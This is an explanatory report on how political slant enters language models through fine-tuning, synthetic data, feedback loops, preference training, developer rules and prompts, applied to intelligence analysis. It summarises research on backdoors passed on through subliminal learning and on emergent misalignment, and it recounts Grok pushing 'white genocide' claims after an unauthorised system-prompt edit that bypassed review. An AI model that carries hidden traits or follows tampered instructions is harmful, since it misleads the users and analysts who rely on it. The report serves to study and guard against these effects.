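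On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, moved by an average of 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Training sets that a company might use had similar effects. Sixty-two answers to practical business questions produced about three quarters of the rightward shift, and 50 answers on workplace policy from a diversity consultant's point of view produced 90% of the leftward shift. Scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point in all these cases, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the shifts.

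The academic style moved the model further than a chatty style with the same content, and intelligence assessments read more like academic prose. The balanced set moved the model too, to the right of where it had started. An intelligence service that carefully balances its examples may still shift a model, because the model already had a political position before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning shifted Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, by an average of only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. On questions from real opinion surveys, which the researchers scored without using a model as judge, GPT-4.1 moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Adding an equal number of general examples removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one.

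Graham and colleagues suggest that a model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. This would also fit a better-known result. Betley and colleagues reported in Nature in 2026 that models they had trained to write insecure code began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the cause of this spread across topics in "political neurons", single units within the network that affect answers on several political topics.

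Neither explanation makes the results easy to predict. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to support "coastal" teams and another to support "southern" ones. Both models' answers to nine political questions changed, but it is unclear why they changed in the ways they did. Some of the spread may be simple word association. In Graham and colleagues' tests, models with right-leaning training in economics chose "starboard" over "port" about 60% of the time, against 47% for the original model.

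If an intelligence service trains a model on one subject, the training could also affect the model's judgements on others. A model trained to label one navy's manoeuvres hostile might also describe that country's trade offers, or other navies, with more suspicion. This is an inference from experiments on American politics, none of which used intelligence reports.

A service could look for such effects before paying for any training. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and asked it the same test questions. When the examples shifted the model's answers, fine-tuning usually shifted them further in the same direction. The check can miss effects, because fine-tuning sometimes caused a large shift on a subject where the prompt had caused none.

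### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) mentions a culture-specific model whose fine-tuning data were more than half synthetic. An intelligence service with few suitable reports might also use a model to write training examples, and might expect to catch any slant by reading them.

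Reading the selected analyses may not be enough to detect a slant. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, it also began to favour owls. Misaligned behaviour passed between models in the same way. The effect survived even when the researchers filtered out references to the trait, according to the version in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

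The teacher and the student in the main experiments were copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves faint traces in everything the teacher writes. Training on those traces pushes the student in the same direction, but they have less effect on a model with different internals. Transfer between different models was weaker in that paper's experiments, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small models that differed in size and design.

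Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested preferences for animals, actors and politicians, and found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the standard method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, a service could avoid the problem by training the whole model, though this would cost more.

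Most of this work concerns trivial preferences, such as a liking for owls. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, could also be passed on, but the result depended on the exact set-up. A tendency to overrate one country's hostility is more complicated than a liking for owls, and it is unclear whether it would pass through unrelated text.

Bias is more likely to enter through ordinary wording. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple set of concise answers carried biases between different model families. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect those biases in the text. An intelligence service that used a commercial model to shorten its old reports before training on them could therefore add that model's preferences to a previously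 sound archive.

### When model-written reports enter the archive

Models also write reports, like the one the CIA produced without human help. If the agency adds such reports directly to its archive and later trains a new model on it, that model will learn partly from an earlier model's conclusions.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop makes a bias grow. A simplified version of their analysis fits the naval example. An archive holds *n* reports, and a share *a* of them conclude "hostile". In each round, human analysts add *m* reports, of which a share *h* conclude "hostile", and the model adds *k* reports with a share *g*. The new share is:

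*a*′ = (*n a* + *m h* + *k g*) / (*n* + *m* + *k*)

The service then trains the next model on the enlarged archive. The result depends mostly on *g*, which depends on how the model turns its probabilities into conclusions. When the evidence is ambiguous, a model that samples from its probabilities writes "hostile" 90% of the time, so *g* equals *a*. A model that always gives its most probable answer writes "hostile" every time, so *g* is 100%.

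The table starts with 1,000 reports, 90% of them "hostile", and adds 500 in each round. In the last two rows, human analysts write half of the new reports, and 60% of theirs are "hostile", which is the correct share.

| New reports | Start | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, picks at random | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model only, most probable answer | 90% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
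| Half human, model picks at random | 90% | 85% | 77% | 73% |
| Half human, model gives most probable answer | 90% | 87% | 83% | 82% |

In the last row, the share can never fall below 80%, because each round adds 250 "hostile" reports from the model and 150 from the analysts. The human figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if analysts judge each case independently. An analyst who starts from the model's draft may well keep its conclusion.

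A service would not want a model to pick conclusions at random, since the same evidence should lead to the same judgement. It can instead have the model report its probability. Under Directive 203, a model that had learned 90% when the correct probability was 60% would write "very likely" each time instead of "likely", and the next model would learn to do the same. The slant would stop growing but not disappear.

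Taori and Hashimoto also proved that if each model's outputs are at most δ more biased than its training data, the total growth in bias is at most δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. That is 2δ when humans write half of the new reports and 10δ when they write a tenth. With no new human reports, there is no limit. The proof assumes that the new human reports resemble the original ones, so the limit covers only the slant that the loop adds to the archive's original slant.

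### Experiments on repeated training

In the political experiment closest to this loop, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, on 1,518 American news articles. A third of the articles came from left-leaning outlets, a third from centrist ones and a third from right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained the model on its own articles for ten rounds. A separate program rated 46.8% of the original model's articles as right-leaning. The share rose to 53.7% after training on the real articles and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round. In one article, the wording changed from "undocumented" immigrants to "illegal" immigrants.

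The researchers generated the text without random choice, so the growth fits Taori and Hashimoto's account. The articles also became largely incoherent by the tenth round, which a service would notice. Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round prevented both problems, and the right-leaning share ended at 41.9%.

The same remedy failed when the original articles were one-sided. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles from centrist outlets only, and the share of centrist output grew from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept some of the real articles in each round. Old human reports therefore protect an archive only if they were balanced. They would not help in the naval example, because the human analysts had already written "hostile" too often.

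Bias can also grow while a standard measure of quality improves. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies that it had partly written. Their score for the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. They calculated perplexity on the text used for training in each round, so, like a test on held-back reports from a slanted archive, it does not detect bias in the text itself. When they generated the biographies in a different way, however, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth.

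The broadest study, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), found that traits seldom grow when each generation of a model is trained on text from the one before. The researchers gave newer models one of seven traits, including sycophancy and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. A trait clearly grew in only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents. With question-and-answer examples, growth depended on small changes in the setup. A superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started it with 24 examples but faded almost to nothing when they used 26. When traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into strings of emojis.

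Preference training was the exception. When Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's, and continued training the same model in each round, traits grew reliably and the text stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in each round. Restarting helped less in Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, where the gap still reached 18.3, compared with 20.4 without restarting.

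These results make runaway slant in an archive less likely than the GPT-2 experiment suggests, especially if a service restarts from the same general model each time. But existing slant may persist. With enough examples, a trait in Roe and colleagues' experiments lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing. If the same happened in a service's archive that began at 90%, it would still be at 90% after 20 rounds.

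A loop can also change which subjects the archive covers. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues consider a model that serves one group of users badly, so that fewer of that group's questions reach the next round of training data. Analysts might likewise stop asking a model about countries it handles poorly. The archive would then hold fewer reports on those countries for the next model to learn from.

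Services can limit these effects by recording which reports a model wrote, then either leaving those reports out of training or including only those that later events have confirmed or refuted. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists this kind of filtering among the remedies for models that deteriorate when they train on their own output. Keeping an accurate record is harder when an analyst and a model both write a report. If an analyst rewrites the evidence section of a model's draft but keeps its key judgement, labelling the report as human-written would let the model's conclusion back into the training data.

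## Slant from preference training and developers' rules

When an intelligence service fine-tunes a commercial model on its archive, the developer has already put that model through preference training. The service normally cannot see the raters' choices or the answers the model gave before that training. Several companies do publish some of their rules on political topics, which the service can read.

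### From raters' choices to a score

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, break preference training into three steps. Once raters have chosen between pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*)))

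This is σ(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)) written out in full. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding five points to every answer's score leaves the probabilities the same.

In the last step, the language model writes answers and an algorithm adjusts it to maximise this quantity:

(average score of its answers) − β × KL(π, π₀)

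Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained writes answer *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability for the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the answers the model writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they drift apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, the best solution is to give the top-scoring answer every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains. With it, the best solution is:

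π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

In the earlier example of the collision between the coast guard ship and the fishing boat, draft *A* says the ship was on "patrol", and draft *B* calls its voyage an "intrusion". If 60 out of 100 raters prefer *A*, the formula puts *A*'s score log(60/40), or about 0.41, above *B*'s.

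Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. At 0.1, training multiplies the odds of *A* by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the starting model wrote each draft half the time, the trained model writes "patrol" 98% of the time. The table gives results for other majorities and for a starting model that seldom wrote *A*.

| Raters who prefer *A* | Trained model writes *A*, if it started at 50% | Trained model writes *A*, if it started at 10% |
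|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 14% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 60% | 98% | 87% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The last column shows why it is hard to attribute a model's slant to raters alone. With a 55% majority for *A*, the trained model still writes *B* more often because the starting model favoured *B* so heavily. If the starting model never wrote *A*, no majority could make the trained model write it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., 2024) calls the complete loss of a minority's preferred answer "preference collapse".

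The formula describes the result of perfect training, and a real run may stop short of it. Developers also sometimes want a lopsided result, because exaggerating the majority preference corrects for careless ratings. In a widely used set of preference data from Anthropic, raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. But the same exaggeration occurs when raters disagree for political reasons. An analyst who asked such a model for the collision report ten times would probably get the word "patrol" every time, with no sign that 40% of the raters had preferred the other word.

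Slocum and colleagues weaken the effect by splitting the penalty into two parts, one for variety and one for staying close to the starting model. A suitable setting brings the 98% back to 60%, but in practice they stopped well short of it because the quality of the writing began to fall.

### What a reward model already contains

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model, so the reward model has leanings before they train it on raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open-weight reward models score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top score to versions of "Love", and the one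 built on Meta's Llama gave its top score to "Freedom".

The pattern held across the ten models. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, and it persisted when they trained new reward models with identical data and settings. One-word answers such as "freedom" and "love" are not party positions and are very different from intelligence assessments. Still, two services could hire the same raters and end up with different scores because they started from different models.

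Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked at political and social opinions more directly, using seven open reward models and 493 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. The survey data record how 60 groups of Americans answered. Elle converted each model's scores into a spread of answers and calculated how closely it matched each group's:

match = average over questions of 1 − *d*/(*N* − 1)

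*N* is the number of options on a question's scale, and *d* is how far, on average, answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Identical distributions score 1.

The reward models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and were a worse match for groups with more extreme political views. This fits poorly with the theory that raters are mostly educated progressives who pass on their politics. However, these were 2023 models that anyone could download, and commercial developers may use quite different raters. Companies publish little about who their raters are.

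### Before and after

Elle's survey questions come from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an early study in which Santurkar and colleagues compared models before and after this later training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) summarises its finding that base models, which have only been pretrained, tended to lean right and moved left after fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that in earlier studies, models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than their base versions.

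The lean may begin before the later stages of training, although the evidence above seems to show that those stages create it. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already took the same side as the finished model on the policy issues they tested, and that later training mostly made its positions firmer. The correlation between the model's positions and those in its training text rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after fine-tuning. The later data could well have pushed in the same direction, since left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 4.5 to one in the preference data, compared with about 1.7 to one in pretraining. OLMo 3 was the only model in their study with public data for every stage.

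A base model is also hard to question, because it continues a text instead of answering. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gave the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences. The base model wrote in whatever voice the opening suggested. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as that conservative think tank might, and "The ACLU fights for" as the civil liberties group might. It also wrote that "Medicare for All" would be a disaster. The finished model described both organisations from the outside and listed arguments on both sides of contested questions.

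Tam then examined the model's internal activity, using a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. Tam had found this direction in earlier work on the finished model, using about 190,000 tweets by members of Congress. Along it, the scores for the 84 openings spanned 1.75 in the base model but only 0.40 in the finished one. The direction was still present in the finished model, and artificially strengthening it could make the model write partisan text again, though not always for the expected party. Tam concludes that training had disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its output without deleting it. This would help explain how 200 dry answers about economics could shift GPT-4.1's politics, but nobody has tested that link, and Tam studied only one small model from 2024.

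Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may come partly from the questions. A questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" forces a model to take a side, whereas Tam's openings let it list both sides. This is a fair criticism of claims about everyday chatbot use, but it is less reassuring for intelligence work, because under Directive 203, analysts should make difficult judgements. A model that is balanced only until it has to choose could still slant an assessment.

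In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used forced choices about international incidents, which are closer to an analyst's work. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' order and kept the 31 of 79 scenarios where the two answers were usually consistent. They tested base and finished versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese developers.

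With one exception, the base versions were close to neutral about China. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its base version slightly disfavoured China, but the finished version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. Instructing it to answer neutrally removed about half of this preference or less, depending on the question. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland.

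Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country, but with so few models, coin tosses would produce a result at least this lopsided one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi, from another Chinese developer, moved the other way. When Bladon and Bent let the models give a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's final choices split almost evenly between China and its opponents, although the underlying probabilities still favoured China.

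Bladon and Bent blame people rather than data in their title, a stronger claim than their experiment supports. They acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that their questions fail to bring out, and they cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training. In Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2, the differences came from the text used in training before fine-tuning, because every version had the same fine-tuning. A base model can probably continue a text in many political voices, and later training selects and strengthens one of them. If so, both stages matter. Outsiders cannot check this explanation on the leading commercial models because the companies do not release the base versions.

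### Training for truth

Developers also train models to be accurate, and Fulay and colleagues asked whether this could produce a political lean by itself. They first tested three existing reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements, and the gap was bigger for larger models.

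Those models had learned from ordinary human preferences, which might include political ones. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They combined base models of three sizes with four sets of facts, about science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new models still scored the left-leaning statements higher.

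To keep political content from causing the lean, the researchers removed the examples that touched on politics before training, about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. They also tried a very simple model that uses only runs of three words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning ones merely shared a style. Style might explain the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three sets.

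Both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning position higher on taxes, and the left-leaning one higher on climate, energy and labour unions. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. If the models had simply learned the truth, the truth would have to lean right on taxes. The models may also have picked up from pretraining which side's writers tend to cite scientific findings, and scored the statements by association. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements for both sides, so its own slant could have made one side sound more plausible.

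### How written rules act

A developer's rules can reach a model through instructions to human raters, a second model that ranks answers in the raters' place, or the system prompt. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its rules directly in training, both to generate examples and to rank answers. In the formula, a rule adds to *r*(*y*) for answers that follow it. If graders consistently gave an extra 0.4 points to answers that present both sides, training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of such an answer by about 55.

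Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company wants its model Claude to handle political topics. Claude should be factually accurate, avoid volunteering opinions, and prefer neutral words to loaded ones. It should also be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. In training, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a list of character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that the system prompt repeats the neutrality instructions in every conversation on the company's own site.

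OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of an earlier edition. Under these, the model is to assume an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and treat no topic as off limits beyond the general safety rules. It is also not to help with targeted manipulation of political views.

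Anthropic and OpenAI agree on much, including a ban on political manipulation. Anthropic puts more weight on the model's manner and on keeping its opinions out of the answer. OpenAI's headings put objectivity first and call for a model that can present the range of opinion. Under either company's rules, someone has to decide which questions have a settled answer. Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", so whether a grader rewards a plain statement or a list of views depends on whether the grader thinks the question is settled.

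The difficult cases for an intelligence service are outside American politics. A rule that favours neutral terms doesn't settle whether "annexed" is a loaded or an accurate word for what Russia did to Crimea. If graders reward balance on that question, the model will learn to give equal weight to the Russian and Ukrainian accounts, and if they treat the matter as settled, it will learn to state one account as fact. Anthropic acknowledges that its test of even-handedness dealt mainly with current American debates.

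Refusal rules can also cause omission. Claude avoids writing rhetoric that someone could use as propaganda. This is sensible for the public, but an analyst might legitimately want an example of the leaflet a foreign party is likely to print. Rules against taking sides could lead a model to list three explanations for a troop movement even when the evidence clearly favours one. Anthropic lets customers who build their own products on Claude set different standards and replace the system prompt, but the effects of the training remain.

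Models do not always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 did worse than its average on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions. Anthropic's latest rules, in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), rely more on the model's judgement and less on fixed instructions. This may suit unusual cases better, but it makes it harder for a customer to predict from the text which questions the model will treat as settled.

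### Political figures, by region

If developers' choices matter, models from different countries should describe the same people differently. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this with 19 models and 3,991 political figures. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study.

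Buyl and colleagues asked each model to tell them about a person, in up to six languages, without asking for its opinion. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each person with the causes he or she supported or opposed, such as the European Union or workers' rights, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

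American models questioned in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models questioned in Chinese. The Chinese models were more positive about many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Russian models favoured critics of the European Union and the United States, and Western models favoured supporters of equality, minority rights and human rights. The language of the questions had a similar effect to the model's region, so the results for Chinese models questioned in Chinese reflect both.

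Models from the same country also differed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, rated supporters of national sovereignty more highly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was more favourable to China and Russia, while Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu targets the Chinese market and Alibaba targets international users.

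This test is the closest of these to the profiles of foreign leaders that intelligence services write. A model that describes an opposition politician coolly could slant such a profile. However, each model graded its own description, and it may have rated slanted text as neutral because it applied the same assumptions in writing and grading. The differences between countries could therefore be larger or smaller than the ratings suggest.

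Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and their title claims more than their results can establish. Results from a different test were more mixed. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models act as delegates and vote on 5,602 past United Nations General Assembly resolutions. Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese, tended to vote against China's actual position. Gemini agreed with the United States less than with almost any other country.

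### Competing explanations of the lean in Western models

Researchers mostly agree that Western models lean left on social questions, at least when a questionnaire forces them to choose. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent work has found a smaller lean than early tests did, and has shown that changing a question's format can shift it. Researchers disagree about what causes the lean.

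Musk argues that models take on the philosophy of the communities that develop them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. OpenAI replies that any biases are "bugs, not features". In Musk's favour, *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that all but Grok of the eight models it tested leaned left. But the political ranking of the companies' models changes from test to test. Gemini was the most progressive American model in Buyl and colleagues' study, yet when Zhang and colleagues asked four models for neutral summaries of political news, Gemini's were slightly closer to right-leaning coverage than the others'. If a company's politics determined its model's politics, the rankings should be more stable, unless the companies changed course between versions.

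Others suspect that the raters cause the slant. A modest majority of raters could produce a strong lean, as the 60/40 arithmetic shows. Santurkar and colleagues' comparison fits this account, but Elle's finding about Southerners does not. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) argues that the web text used in pretraining is the more likely cause, because models from different companies lean the same way by similar amounts.

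*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the lean follows from developers' aim of training models to follow values such as honesty and avoiding harm. Fulay and colleagues' results lend this view some support. The explanation is strongest for questions of fact, such as whether people are warming the climate. Accuracy cannot explain why a model supports a higher minimum wage, because people who agree on the likely effects can still disagree about whether the policy is worth having.

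Experiments could distinguish between these accounts, and some would be fairly cheap with open-weight models. Researchers could test the raters' influence by having left-leaning, right-leaning and mixed panels judge the same pairs of answers, then training a copy of one base model on each panel's judgments. If raters cause the lean, the copies should differ widely. If all three lean left by about the same amount, the cause lies in the base model or in the answers the raters were given. A developer could test one of its rules by training one copy with the rule and one without. The public will learn little about the leading models this way unless companies release versions from before and after each stage of training.

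Finding out whether a model leans left only because it is accurate takes a different test, one that separates facts from values. Researchers could collect factual questions with known answers, half of them awkward for the left and half awkward for the right. If accuracy explains the lean, the model should do equally well on both halves, rather than making more mistakes when the truth suits the right. An intelligence service could build the same test from old forecasts about foreign governments, using only events that happened after the model's training data ends, so that the model could not have learned the outcomes in training.

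## Slant that arises when the model is used

A model's parameters stay the same after training, but two analysts who ask it about the same event can get differently slanted assessments. The analyst's question is often only a small part of the text the software gives the model.

Typically the text begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator that users normally do not see. Any documents that the software has fetched come next, followed by the earlier conversation and the question. The model then computes:

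*p*(answer | system prompt, documents, conversation, question)

Changing anything after the bar can change the answer. A model must have this flexibility to summarise a new report, but the same flexibility lets anyone who controls an input slant an assessment without retraining the model.

### System prompts and the Grok incidents

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions from users of the social network X by telling them about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. This continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

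xAI traced the answers to the system prompt. Someone had changed it at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as IT-Online reports. It did not say who was responsible, and Neowin (2025) adds that the person had got around xAI's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

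Outsiders must rely on the company's account of the cause, but the behaviour appeared suddenly and lasted only hours, which fits an edited prompt better than retraining. Such an edit can affect every user at once and requires almost no resources.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. This sort of change is more worrying for intelligence work. An irrelevant paragraph about South Africa is easy to spot, whereas an assessment that leaves out one group of sources can look complete.

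It can also be hard to tell whether a particular answer comes from the system prompt or from training. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll during the same period, and that xAI did not clarify whether the May change was responsible.

The US military has since made plans to use the same company's model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified defence networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies, including xAI's owner, SpaceX, to put models on classified networks.

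A model on a classified network would probably have a different system prompt from the public chatbot, so an analyst could learn little about it from the prompts that xAI publishes. If the department writes the prompt, an official gains the power that the unnamed xAI employee had. Joe Kent had to ask intelligence officials to rewrite the Venezuela assessment, and they could refuse. An official who can edit a system prompt could influence every draft the model writes without asking an analyst to change anything.

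### Language, format and persona

Commercial models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether the language of a question has a similar effect on answers about Russia's war against Ukraine. It used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One was Google's Gemma 3 12B. The other three were versions of Gemma that separate teams had fine-tuned, Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian and Saiga for Russian.

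The researchers chose ten claims that Russia makes about the war, for example that Ukraine has a "Nazi" government and that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Each model had to divide 100% between the Russian account and the account that international scholarship supports. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with no system prompt. These are the averages when they asked in Russian and told the model to analyse the evidence:

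| Model | Adapted for | Average probability for the scholarly account |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General use | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

Lapa rated the Russian account as more likely on six of the ten claims. The gap between the models' averages changed with the language of the question. With the same analytical prompt, Saiga's average was 15 points above Lapa's in English, 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian.

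On the claim about a "Nazi" government, Lapa gave the scholarly account 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both listed mostly the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties. Saiga described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as a respectable position in a historical debate. An analyst who checked only the facts in the two answers would have found little difference between them.

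Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga learned from Russian writing that rebuts these claims, while Lapa learned mostly from literature and everyday Ukrainian. They did not examine the training data, so this is a guess. MamayLM's score also shows that a model can be adapted for Ukrainian without weakening it in this way.

The format of the question mattered too. Under the analytical prompt, the model had to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments for each side, avoid listing equal numbers if the evidence was unequal, and then give a percentage. Under the conversational prompt, it had to write about three sentences on each position before giving the percentage. The analytical version is closer to the Directive 203 standards for analysts, so one might expect it to reduce slant.

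It did not do so reliably. When the researchers asked Gemma in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, it gave that position 75% in the conversational format but only 35% in the analytical one. Its analytical answer listed seven arguments for a distinct nation and six against, and concluded that the evidence in favor was significantly stronger, which is inconsistent with the 35%. Gemma may have attached the number to the wrong position, which would be a serious error in an assessment but not slant.

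Across all ten claims in Russian, the analytical prompt helped MamayLM and hurt Gemma relative to the other models. MamayLM's average was 8.5 points above the four-model mean with the analytical prompt and 0.4 points below it with the conversational one. Gemma's was one point above the mean with the analytical prompt and about six points above it with the conversational one. Some of these shifts may come from changes in the other models' scores, which also affect the mean.

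The models were steadier on some subjects. All four gave 75% to the scholarly account of Russia's annexation of Crimea when asked in Russian with the analytical prompt. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this to the large body of international legal documents on the annexation. However, two of the four answers were identical word for word, which is odd for separately fine-tuned models and makes the result harder to interpret. Lapa never gave less than 60% to the documented account of the killings at Bucha, in any language or format.

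The experiment covers one family of small models, one war and ten claims. The researchers ran every question five times with the randomness removed from the models' output, so the repeats add no evidence about how other wordings would perform. The experiment still shows that an intelligence service cannot judge a model's slant by testing it in only one language, or assume that a careful-looking template will remove it.

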